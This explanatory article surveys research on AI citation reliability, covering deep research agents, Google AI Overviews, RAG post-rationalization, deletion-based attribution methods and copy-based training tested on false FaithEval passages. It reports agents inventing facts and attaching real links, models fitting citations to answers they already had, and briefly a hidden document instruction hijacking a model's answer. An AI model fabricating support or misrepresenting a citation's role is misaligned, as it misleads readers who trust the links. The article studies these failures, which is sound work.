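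3. Another program downloads the linked pages.
4. Each pair gets three scores of 1 or 0: whether the link works, whether the page is on the sentence's topic, and whether the page supports the sentence's specific facts.

A language model judges topic and support. It gives 0 for support if the page contradicts the facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a follow-up from the same group. A sentence describes the Taylor series, a tool in calculus, as a finite sum and links to an online textbook. The link works and the textbook covers the Taylor series, so the first two scores are 1. But the textbook defines it as an infinite sum, so the support score is 0.

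Onweller and colleagues call the last score "Fact Check" and describe the results as factual accuracy, although it measures only support.

### Results for 14 models

The study covered 11 proprietary models and three open ones, with 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
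| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All the proprietary models scored at least 94% on whether links worked and over 80% on whether sources were on topic, but only 39–77% on whether sources supported the claims. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, yet fewer than half of its citations passed the support check.

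The open models produced reports with valid citations for only 17–40% of the questions, so their scores are based on few reports. The number of questions per model is also unclear. Every success rate in the results is a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, which fits 30 questions per model but not 130.

Onweller and colleagues argue that the more a model cites, the less well its sources support its claims, perhaps because it has more passages to mix up. GPT-5 Mini fits this pattern, with 1,272 cited claims and the lowest support of the proprietary models. But the pattern is loose. GPT-5.2 had slightly better support than three of the five Claude models, even though OpenAI's models cited the most.

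### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues directly tested the effect of searching by limiting how many tool calls two models could make. A tool call is one use of an outside program, such as a web search. The table gives the share of citations that passed the support check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
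| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores for links and topic never fell below 92%. A user who checked only those would not notice any decline.

The paper gives the average fall in support as about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. Support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 79% and 28% of their respective starting scores.

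Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 did not decline steadily. Of the 62 points it lost, 53 went in two steps, from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150. The paper does not report how many citations each percentage is based on, and some counts may be small. For example, 78.6% could be 11 out of 14. GPT-5.4 also scored higher in the main comparison (47.7%) than at any limit from 10 calls upward, which suggests that the exact figures depend on the questions or settings. The experiment tested only two models, and their declines were very different, so it can't establish how badly searching harms models in general.

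### What could inflate the failures

Some of the measured failures may come from how the program pairs sentences with links. When a link follows several sentences without links, the program applies it to all of them. Suppose a report says in three sentences that a factory opened in 2019, employs 400 people and doubled its output last year, with one link at the end. If the writer meant the link only for the output, the other two sentences may fail. But many writers use one link for a whole passage, and ignoring the earlier sentences would leave unsupported claims untested.

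The judge also receives one linked page at a time, whereas ALCE's recall measure combines all the passages a sentence cites. If one page gives a town's founding date and another gives the date of its railway, neither page alone supports a sentence that states both, so both citations fail. This could also help explain the search-depth result, because an agent that reads more pages can combine more of them in a sentence.

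The topic judge receives only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words. The paper does not state whether the support judge has the same limit. If it does, the support judge treats any fact further down the page as absent.

A measure of support should count a claim as a failure if the fact is absent from the cited page, but this makes the score easy to misread. A support score of 48% means that the cited pages don't support the other 52% of claims, but those claims aren't necessarily false or contradicted by the pages. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) avoids this confusion by labelling claims as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence.

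The judge may also be too strict. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgments, and they don't name the model or report how often people agreed with it. Leung and colleagues later tested eight possible judges on 624 pairs of claims and links whose labels a person had reviewed. The pairs came from a single report on 25 topics, and the researchers had planted errors in about 60% of the claims. The judges caught 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error, but rejected 18–47% of the citations that did support their claims. In Verma's legal test, models were often too lenient towards pages on the right topic, so a judge's bias may depend on the kind of error.

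Strict judging could account for only about a quarter of GPT-5.4's failures. The judge accepted 76.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations, so if all of those citations were good, it wrongly rejected 23.2% of them, and if some were bad, it rejected a smaller share of the good ones. At a rejection rate of 23.2%, GPT-5.4's true support would be at most 62%, up from the measured 47.7%. This estimate assumes that the judge was equally strict with every model, and it does not correct for how sentences were paired with links.

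### Where claims and sources come apart

A deep research system often consists of several agents that pass text to one another. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this process to a game of telephone and trace where the errors arise in three leading open-source systems.

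They compared sentences from each agent with the text that agent had received, and counted a sentence as a hallucination if the text did not fully support it. In the other three kinds of error, the agent relied on text that had no citation, dropped the citations altogether, or kept too few of them. To trace an error in the final report, they started with the orchestrator and worked back through the agents until they found one that had made a mistake. The table shows the results for 20 research questions.

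| System | Orchestrator's model | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2 | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5 | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In the two systems with stronger models, the final report often had a basis in the agents' notes but did not cite it properly. MS-Agent sometimes cited an internal note by its code, which means nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, tended to invent precise statistics and attach them to real sources.

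The orchestrator's share of the blame partly reflects the tracing method. Working back from the report, the tracing stops at the first mistake it finds, so it misses any earlier mistake behind the same sentence. The orchestrator also writes the text that readers see, while many of the other agents' errors never reach the report. When Hirsch and colleagues checked AI-Q's agents separately, they found errors in 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences and 70.8% of the researcher's.

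Agents that handled one page at a time were much more reliable. Errors affected 3.8% of the excerpts that AI-Q's searcher took from single pages, but 62.0% of its summaries of all the pages found for a query. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had an error rate of 0.9%. Agents therefore seem to make more errors when they combine sources, which would fit the search-depth result, though the agents also ran on different models.

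In one AI-Q error, the searcher agent summarized articles about a new US Space Force office for activity between the Earth and the Moon, and invented a commitment to put tracking data into shared databases. The researcher repeated the commitment and attached links to two real articles. The orchestrator included it in the report with three links. Both later agents reported their input faithfully, so the invented commitment reached the reader with citations to articles that did not contain it.

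In another case, the researcher invented commands for a Google cloud service and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator replaced the commands with a vaguer description and kept the link, which made the invention harder to spot.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple remedies on AI-Q: telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and replacing the researchers' notes with excerpts from the pages they cited. Each raised citation recall by about five points, from 64.5% to almost 70%, without making the reports worse. The standard errors are three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The tracing also relies on a judge whose labels matched those of human annotators for only 76% of 50 sentences.

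In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied how much of each source a small model on a laptop could read. When the excerpts grew from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%. This suggests that more text does not always overload a model, but 1,500 characters is only a few paragraphs, and the study did not vary the number of searches.

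### What the citation measures leave out

Chaganti also gave the model the papers that human experts had cited on each topic, instead of those its own search had found. With the longer excerpts, support was 58% for either set, so the support score could not be used to detect that the model's own search had missed most of the experts' papers.

A report can also be one-sided even when its sources support every claim, as with the neglected papers on muscle disease. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) makes this point about deep research agents, whose early findings influence what they search for next.

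Agents can also improve some citation scores by citing less. DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark by Du and colleagues (2025) that supplied some of the questions for *Cited but Not Verified*, can detect this because it uses two measures. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that support their claims, and effective citations is the average number of supporting citations per task. An agent that makes only a few safe citations can score well on the first but will score low on the second.

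*Beyond Single-shot Writing* addresses the same problem by using two measures with different denominators. "Citation faithfulness" is the share of linked claims that their sources support, and "claim groundedness" is the share of all claims that sources support. If a report contains 100 claims and links 40 of them to sources, and those sources support 30, its faithfulness is 75% and its groundedness is 30%.

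*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, checks separately whether a cited law exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim it is cited for. The last two checks distinguish a misdescribed law from one that is described accurately but cited for the wrong point.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced those tested in *Cited but Not Verified*, but the results available for them use different measures. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored nine deep research systems on 40 tasks. Its evidence score, from 0 to 100, combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the report. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.1, Kimi K3 76.6, Claude Opus 5 69.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 46.1.

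These scores are not percentages of supported citations, so they do not show whether support has improved since the earlier models. The automatic judge agreed with people only 58.75% of the time about which of two reports had better evidence, its lowest rate for any of the five qualities tested. Some of the researchers work for Meituan, whose system came second with 83.6.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026) tests newer models on 230 real financial requests, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. A judge first checks whether the record of the agent's searches and calculations supports each claim, then looks for outside evidence on whether the claim is true. A claim counts as a hallucination only if it both lacks support in the record and conflicts with outside evidence.

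| System | Claims that were true but lacked support in the record | Responses with at least one hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, run in Codex | 14.78% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run in Pi | 1.48% | 41.7% |

GPT-6 Astra made many more true claims without recorded support, perhaps from memory, but very few of its responses contained a hallucination. If a test treated every claim without recorded support as a hallucination, then across the 18 combinations, 43–91% of the claims it flagged would be true.

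An agent can also repeat its source accurately and still be wrong. If a search tool returns a wrong figure and the agent repeats it, *AgenticFinBench* classifies the claim as grounded, because the error came from the source. The benchmark can still deduct points, but only because it also checks the figure against other evidence.

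## Google's AI Overviews: more correct answers, fewer supported by their links

Far more people read Google's AI Overviews than research reports by AI agents. An overview is a short answer with links that Google's Gemini model writes from web pages. It appears above the ordinary search results, where it is the first thing that Google's 2.5 billion monthly users see, according to Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*

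In April 2026, The New York Times published an analysis of Google's AI Overviews by Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models. After Google switched to a newer model, the answers were correct more often, but the pages they linked to fully supported them less often.

### What Oumi measured

Oumi tested the overviews with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Gemini 3 had replaced it. It used GPT-5 to compare each overview with the known answer, and its own checker, HallOumi++, to assess whether the linked text supported each claim.

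Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reprints the newspaper's article. It reports that correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell:

- Gemini 2: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) = 54%
- Gemini 3: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) = 40%

Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), defines the figures differently. There, 37% and 56% are shares of all overviews, and they come from only 158 questions for which Oumi had usable links in both rounds.

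| Result on the 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Either way, the share of correct and fully supported answers fell by about 14 points. That is about 22 fewer overviews out of 158, probably too many to be due to chance. Oumi also checked 1,609 overviews, all by Gemini 3. Of the 1,472 correct ones, 57% contained at least one unsupported claim.

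Gemini 2 would rank above Gemini 3 on support alone, even though it was less accurate. Webb does not report how many incorrect overviews had full support on the 158 questions, but that number could not change the ranking. At least 52% of Gemini 2's overviews had full support, while Gemini 3's total would be only 44% even if all its incorrect overviews had full support.

The newspaper's examples include errors of both kinds. One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. It linked to a Facebook post without the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another stated there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, though it linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member.

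### Google's objections and the checker's errors

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models without web access and chose questions that at least one model had failed. Google prefers its own version, which has about a quarter as many questions and uses fact-checked answers. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three points of each other.

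Google's objections matter more for the error rate than for the comparison between versions, since both versions answered the same questions. Obscure questions may also have fewer good pages to link to, so the rate of unsupported claims could be lower on everyday searches. Oumi's figure was about a third, while *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found 11.0% unsupported among 98,020 claims from overviews on trending searches. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of those claims, and the retrieved text did not address another 7.0%.

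Another likely reason for the gap is that Oumi judged claims against the text fragments that Google's links point to, while Xu and colleagues collected the full pages. If a page confirms a claim two paragraphs below the linked fragment, Oumi's method can count the claim as unsupported.

HallOumi++ can also make mistakes, and Oumi checked it by hand on only a small sample. For 25 correct overviews, Webb reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Agnoli and colleagues tested the older public version, HallOumi, on 100 statements from overviews about health. Its labels matched human judgments on 81, and in 16 of the 19 mismatches it labeled as unsupported a statement that people considered supported. After correcting for such errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements.

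The newer checker may be less strict. If the checking was equally strict in both rounds, the fall in support would remain, although a strict checker is more likely to mark longer overviews as unsupported because they contain more claims. The comparison also cannot show that Gemini 3 caused the fall, because Google could have changed how it picks links at the same time.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its links supported it.

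### Right answers with links that do not support them

Part of the explanation is that Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, but as fully supported only if the links backed every claim in it. The 1,609 overviews contained about three claims each, so one unsupported detail could keep an overview from counting as fully supported even if the links backed its answer. Extra details can also be wrong without affecting the correctness score. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a baseball player, but the wrong date of death.

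In other cases the links may not support even the answer. Gemini could have found the answer on a page it did not link to, or learned it in training. Google's test found that Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time, so it can answer many questions correctly without looking them up. Webb notes that Oumi could not see what text Gemini had received, so Oumi's analysis cannot show which explanation is right.

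Even when a link supports an answer, the system may also not have used it to produce that answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports a claim and contributive if it helped cause the model's output. If a model misreads a page and makes a false statement as a result, the page contributed to the statement but does not corroborate it.

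### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call post-rationalization, where a model fits citations to an answer it already has. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers, on questions people had typed into Google.

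1. The model answers from five Wikipedia passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers paste the cited phrase, "Carl Weathers", into a different passage, such as one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. If the phrase comes back, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

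In this example, the model cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage. The researchers tried three kinds of passage.

| Passage that received the phrase | Cases in which the phrase came back | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

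The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful. It excludes 226 cases in which the second answer did not repeat the planted phrase. Including them lowers the rate to 39%.

The result is still troubling, because a few matching words were often enough for the model to cite a passage. When the model received only the altered passage, it gave the original phrase in just 14–21% of cases, so most altered passages could not have produced the answer. But the test does not show that the answers came from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations and may well have based its answer on those passages.

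Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. They allowed one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one, and they counted every case, whether or not the phrase reappeared. When they planted four words in a passage the model had retrieved but not cited, the citation moved there for 9–15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on one based on other web pages.

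In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon in which the Joker appears. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead. That citation would fail a support check against the original summary, which doesn't mention Ledger.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading. The planted words are in the passage, so a model told to answer from the passages might be following that instruction when it cites that passage. This reading is fairly plausible for the cartoon, because a text about the Joker that ends in "Heath Ledger plays the" nearly states the answer, but it is much less plausible for Nixon's speech.

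They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, but it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to see what makes it cite. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal values from one run into the other to find which parts changed the citation. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The part of the model's state that represented the answer was not among the strongest influences. By strengthening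 the components involved in citing, they restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. At least in this small model, citing and answering seem to be partly separate processes.

### Removing a source

A deletion test measures more directly whether a model relies on the passage it cites. Researchers remove that passage, keep everything else the same, and measure how likely the model is to give the same answer. Suppose a model states that a lighthouse is 31 metres tall and cites one of five passages. The table gives invented probabilities of that answer in three situations.

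| Text in the prompt | Only the cited passage gives the height | Another passage gives it too | The model remembers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five passages | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All except the cited one | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Only the cited one | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

In the first situation, the probability drops sharply when the cited passage is removed, so the model depended on it. In the other two, the probability hardly changes. Removing all the passages distinguishes these two, because only a model that learned the height in training can still give it.

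A large drop is good evidence of reliance, but a missing drop does not prove that the model ignored the passage. The model may have taken the height from that passage and turned to memory or the other passage only after the deletion. Duplicates are common. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that passages retrieved for one question tend to overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents: if every agent has an identical copy, removing any one agent appears to make no difference.

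### ContextCite: many random deletions

Deleting one sentence at a time is slow for long documents, because the model has to run once for every sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the work by deleting random sets of sentences, about half of the text each time. After each deletion they record p, the probability that the model assigns to its original statement. They then fit a simple equation:

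log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here b is a constant, v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if not, and the weight w₁ estimates how much that sentence contributed. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This works with few runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the effect.

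Random deletion also handles duplicates better than deleting one sentence at a time. If two sentences state the same fact, both are missing in about a quarter of the runs, so each can receive about half the credit. With five copies, only about one run in 32 removes them all, so the method may barely detect them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models and three kinds of task. With 32 runs, it matched or beat methods based on similarity of meaning or on the models' internal attention. It was also useful for security. When a hidden instruction in a document had hijacked the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

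If a model answers from memory, ContextCite should give no sentence a high score. But a low score is ambiguous for the same reasons as in the lighthouse example. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, so outsiders cannot easily apply it to AI Overviews. A high score does not mean the source is right, or even that it supports the statement.

### SelfCite: rewarding citations that the model needed

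Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned deletion into a reward for choosing citations:

reward = log p(statement, given only the cited text) − log p(statement, given everything except the cited text)

The reward is high when the model can produce the statement from the cited text but not from the rest of the document. In the lighthouse example, citing the only passage that gives the height yields a reward of log(0.90 / 0.05), or about 2.9. If a second passage also gives the height, citing only one yields almost no reward, but citing both yields about 2.9. If the model can produce the height without the document, no citation yields much reward.

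An 8-billion-parameter model wrote ten possible citations for each statement, and SelfCite kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the citation F1 score, which combines recall and precision, from 73.8 to 77.5 on a benchmark of questions about long documents. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the selected citations, using a method related to DPO. Training alone gave a score of 77.9, and training followed by selection gave 79.1. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

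GPT-4o graded these citations by whether they supported the statements, so the gains show better support. The reward measures something closer to how much the model relied on the cited text. Support and reliance often go together. When Chuang and colleagues graded the citations ContextCite chose for Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, those citations scored 68.9 with 256 runs per statement, compared with 19.7 for the citations the model wrote when asked. Part of that gap may be because small models follow citation instructions poorly.

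Longer citations also tend to earn a higher reward, because citing more text leaves less from which to reconstruct the statement. Chuang and colleagues capped the length and added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs, so that length alone would not distinguish the better one. When they trained without this balancing, the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens and F1 on one dataset fell from 64.1 to 60.5, whereas with balancing it rose to 71.5. But training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 brought F1 back down to 64.4, with citations averaging 195 tokens.

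### Is a citation found afterwards dishonest?

Suppose two systems give the same dose of a drug and link to the same hospital page, which supports it. One took the dose from the page. The other produced it from its training and then searched for a page that matched. A reader can check the dose equally well in both cases, and many people also find their citations after the fact. A scientist who knows a fact may look up a reference for it without misleading anyone, because readers understand that the reference is a place to check.

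The difference matters to readers who don't open the link, and Agnoli and colleagues note that people rarely check overviews against their sources. These readers may assume the dose is the hospital's advice. But if the hospital had recommended something else, the second system would have given the same dose and linked to another page that agreed with it. It may also keep repeating the old dose if the hospital corrects its page.

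A citation found after the answer is still evidence that the claim is true if support is harder to find for false claims than for true ones. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones from memory, then finds supporting pages for 810 of the right ones and 50 of the wrong ones. Of the answers with citations, 94% are right, compared with 90% of all answers. If it finds pages for 90 of the wrong answers instead, both figures are 90%, so an answer with a citation is no more likely to be right. A system that searches only for pages that agree with its answer will also miss contrary evidence, as happened with the claim about muscle disease.

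Adding a citation after writing an answer is misleading when the system presents the source as the basis for that answer, though the practice is not dishonest in itself. Google describes overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results", which implies more clearly that the sources support the overview than that the overview was drawn from them. Van Dort and Heuss, in contrast, told their model never to cite information it had not taken from the document. Under that instruction, a citation for a remembered fact misrepresents where the fact came from, even if the document confirms it. It is harder to say whether the model is being deceptive, since it may have no reliable access to where its answer came from.

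Wallat and colleagues propose that when a model answers from memory, it either leave out the citation or list "model memory" as the source. Leaving out the citation would make the claim harder for readers to check. A label such as "answered from memory, confirmed by this page" could keep the link and make its role clear. Developers should not rely on the model alone to choose the label. They could run the question again without any passages and see whether the answer stays the same, though an unchanged answer would show only that the model could have answered from memory, not that it did.

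## Training models to copy, and testing them on false passages

Several research groups have tried to make answers more reliable by training models to copy from their sources. A model that copies a whole sentence cannot misreport what it says, and readers can check the copy with a text search. But the model also copies the source's mistakes. A common test of this training counts a false answer as correct if the supplied passage states it.

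### A score for quoting from Wikipedia

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, measured how much of a model's answer repeats text from a collection they trusted, mainly Wikipedia. Their QUIP-Score looks up every string of 25 characters in the answer, or about five words, in an index of that collection:

QUIP-Score = (25-character strings in the answer that occur in the collection) / (all 25-character strings in the answer)

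The 25-character strings overlap, so a 100-character quotation contains 76 of them. An exact quotation scores 100%. Changing one character in the middle alters 25 strings and lowers the score to 51/76, or about 67%. Changing the last character alters only one string and lowers the score to 75/76, or about 99%. (Both figures assume that the altered strings occur nowhere else in the collection.) If a quotation ends in "1986" and the model writes "1987", the score therefore barely drops, even if the year is the most important part of the answer.

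Weller and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand, 50 from each quarter of the quoting scale. They found hallucinations in 20% and 22% of answers in the two lowest quarters, 12% in the next and 6% in the highest. Answers that quoted more were generally less likely to contain hallucinations, though the 6% is only three answers.

Researchers also tried to increase quoting by changing the prompt. When they told ChatGPT to use only information "that can be attributed to Wikipedia", its quoting score on questions from Google users rose from 32.8% to 37.0%, and its share of correct answers rose from 32.9% to 33.9%. But quoting more did not always help. A smaller model was asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about forest fires, "Remember, only you can…", and answered "Only you can see me". With the Wikipedia prompt, its explanation contained more text from Wikipedia, but its answer, "Only you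 can remember", was still wrong.

### Quote-Tuning: rewarding the score

*Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) used the QUIP-Score for training. In its method, Quote-Tuning, a model writes several answers to each question. Without human labels, a program picks two of similar length, one of which quotes clearly more from Wikipedia, and DPO trains the model to prefer the one that quotes more.

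The training raised the QUIP-Score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions from Google users. It also raised a related model's score from 25.7% to 59.2% on continuations of Wikipedia passages. In one example, the original model wrongly answered that LeBron James had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who won six, and took much of its wording from Wikipedia.

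On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, although the training rewarded only quoting. The researchers attribute this to Wikipedia's reliability and stress that the collection of texts must be chosen carefully. The reward doesn't depend on whether a quotation is true, so a model trained this way on an unreliable collection would learn to repeat its errors. The score also doesn't distinguish a few long quotations from many short ones, and a model can combine short quotations into a claim that no source makes.

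### CopyPasteLLM: copying from any supplied passage

Quote-Tuning uses a collection that people selected for its quality. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to copy from whatever passage comes with the question. They presented the result, CopyPasteLLM, at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

One study started from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked the unsupported words in six models' answers to 839 questions. The models that copied more had fewer unsupported words. Six models are too few to establish much, and the link is partly true by definition, because a passage supports any sentence copied whole from it.

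Long and colleagues measure copying in two ways. A program goes through the answer and, at each point, finds the longest run of words that also appears in the passage. Each run is called a fragment and can be as short as one word.

- Copy coverage: κ = (sum of the fragments' lengths) / (length of the answer)
- Copy density: δ = (sum of the squared lengths) / (length of the answer)

Coverage is the share of an answer's words that are in fragments copied from the passage. Density gives extra weight to long fragments by squaring their lengths. Suppose a passage reads, "The drug is safe for adults but not for children under twelve", and the answer is "The drug is safe for children under twelve." The answer has eight words, in copied fragments of five ("The drug is safe for") and three ("children under twelve"). Coverage is (5 + 3) / 8, or 100%, and density is (25 + 9) / 8, or 4.25. The answer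 contradicts the passage even though every word is copied from it.

The first stage of the method uses three kinds of prompt to produce answers with a lot of copying:

- CP-Order picks relevant sentences from the passage and arranges them without adding anything.
- CP-Link does the same but adds linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- CP-Refine has one model write an answer and another suggest changes, for up to five rounds or until a copying score reaches 0.99.

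That score is 0.6κ + min(δ^0.25 / 4, 0.4), with a maximum of 1. The sentence about the drug would score 0.96, just short of the target. The reviewing model also checks the answer against the passage, so it could catch the contradiction.

In the second stage, Long and colleagues compare these answers with three ordinary ones to the same question. Automatic checks remove answers with weak support, little copying, poor relevance or awkward language. A language model then compares the rest in pairs, under the instruction "Do not question or doubt the provided context". If the dataset has an answer key, the researchers add the listed answer to the best copying response and a wrong answer to the other copying responses. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the best response. Each question yields about five training pairs, so 365 questions were enough.

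Two-thirds of those questions, 241 of 365, came from a part of FaithEval whose answer key consists of false statements. Without the added answers, accuracy on a different set of false passages often fell close to that of the original model. To get the full gain, the model therefore had to learn to settle on the passage's answer as well as to copy.

### FaithEval: when the false answer is correct

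In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) tested whether models follow a passage that contradicts common knowledge. They took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, picked a wrong option for each, and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of made-up evidence for it. They then gave models the passage and the question, told them to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and scored the wrong option as correct.

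One question is why a tree branch floats on water. The passage's explanation is that wood is magnetic, and its evidence is centuries of supposed observations and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders. A model gets the point for answering "wood is magnetic" but not for answering "wood is buoyant."

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without a passage. With the false passages, it chose the expected false answer only 47.5% of the time, which Ming and colleagues call a significant gap in faithfulness. The much smaller Phi-3-mini chose it 75.7% of the time. A model that knows more science may have more reason to reject the passage. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that making a model more factually accurate can make it less faithful to the supplied text.

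FaithEval results can end up in broader safety scores. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing platform that lists FaithEval under "hallucination", along with TruthfulQA and three other tests, and averages the results. A model can therefore improve its hallucination score by repeating the claim that wood is magnetic, while TruthfulQA penalizes it for repeating common misconceptions.

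### What a score of 92.8% means

Long and colleagues tested CopyPasteLLM on the 759 FaithEval questions they had not used in training, each paired with a false passage. The version based on Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%. The best competing model, trained with a method called Context-DPO, scored 80.2%.

Every passage in this test supports a false answer, so CopyPasteLLM's better score means it gave about 96 more false answers than Context-DPO. At most 7.2% of CopyPasteLLM's answers could have been scientifically correct, compared with at most 19.8% of Context-DPO's. On the tree branch question, a model with a better score is more likely to answer that wood is magnetic.

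The models could not express doubt because the prompt allowed only a single letter as the answer. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model believed the passage or was only following instructions. Long and colleagues examined the model's internal values and concluded that training had mainly weakened its confidence in its own knowledge, while it handled the passage much the same as before. They based this partly on two-dimensional maps of those values, which are weak evidence about what a model believes.

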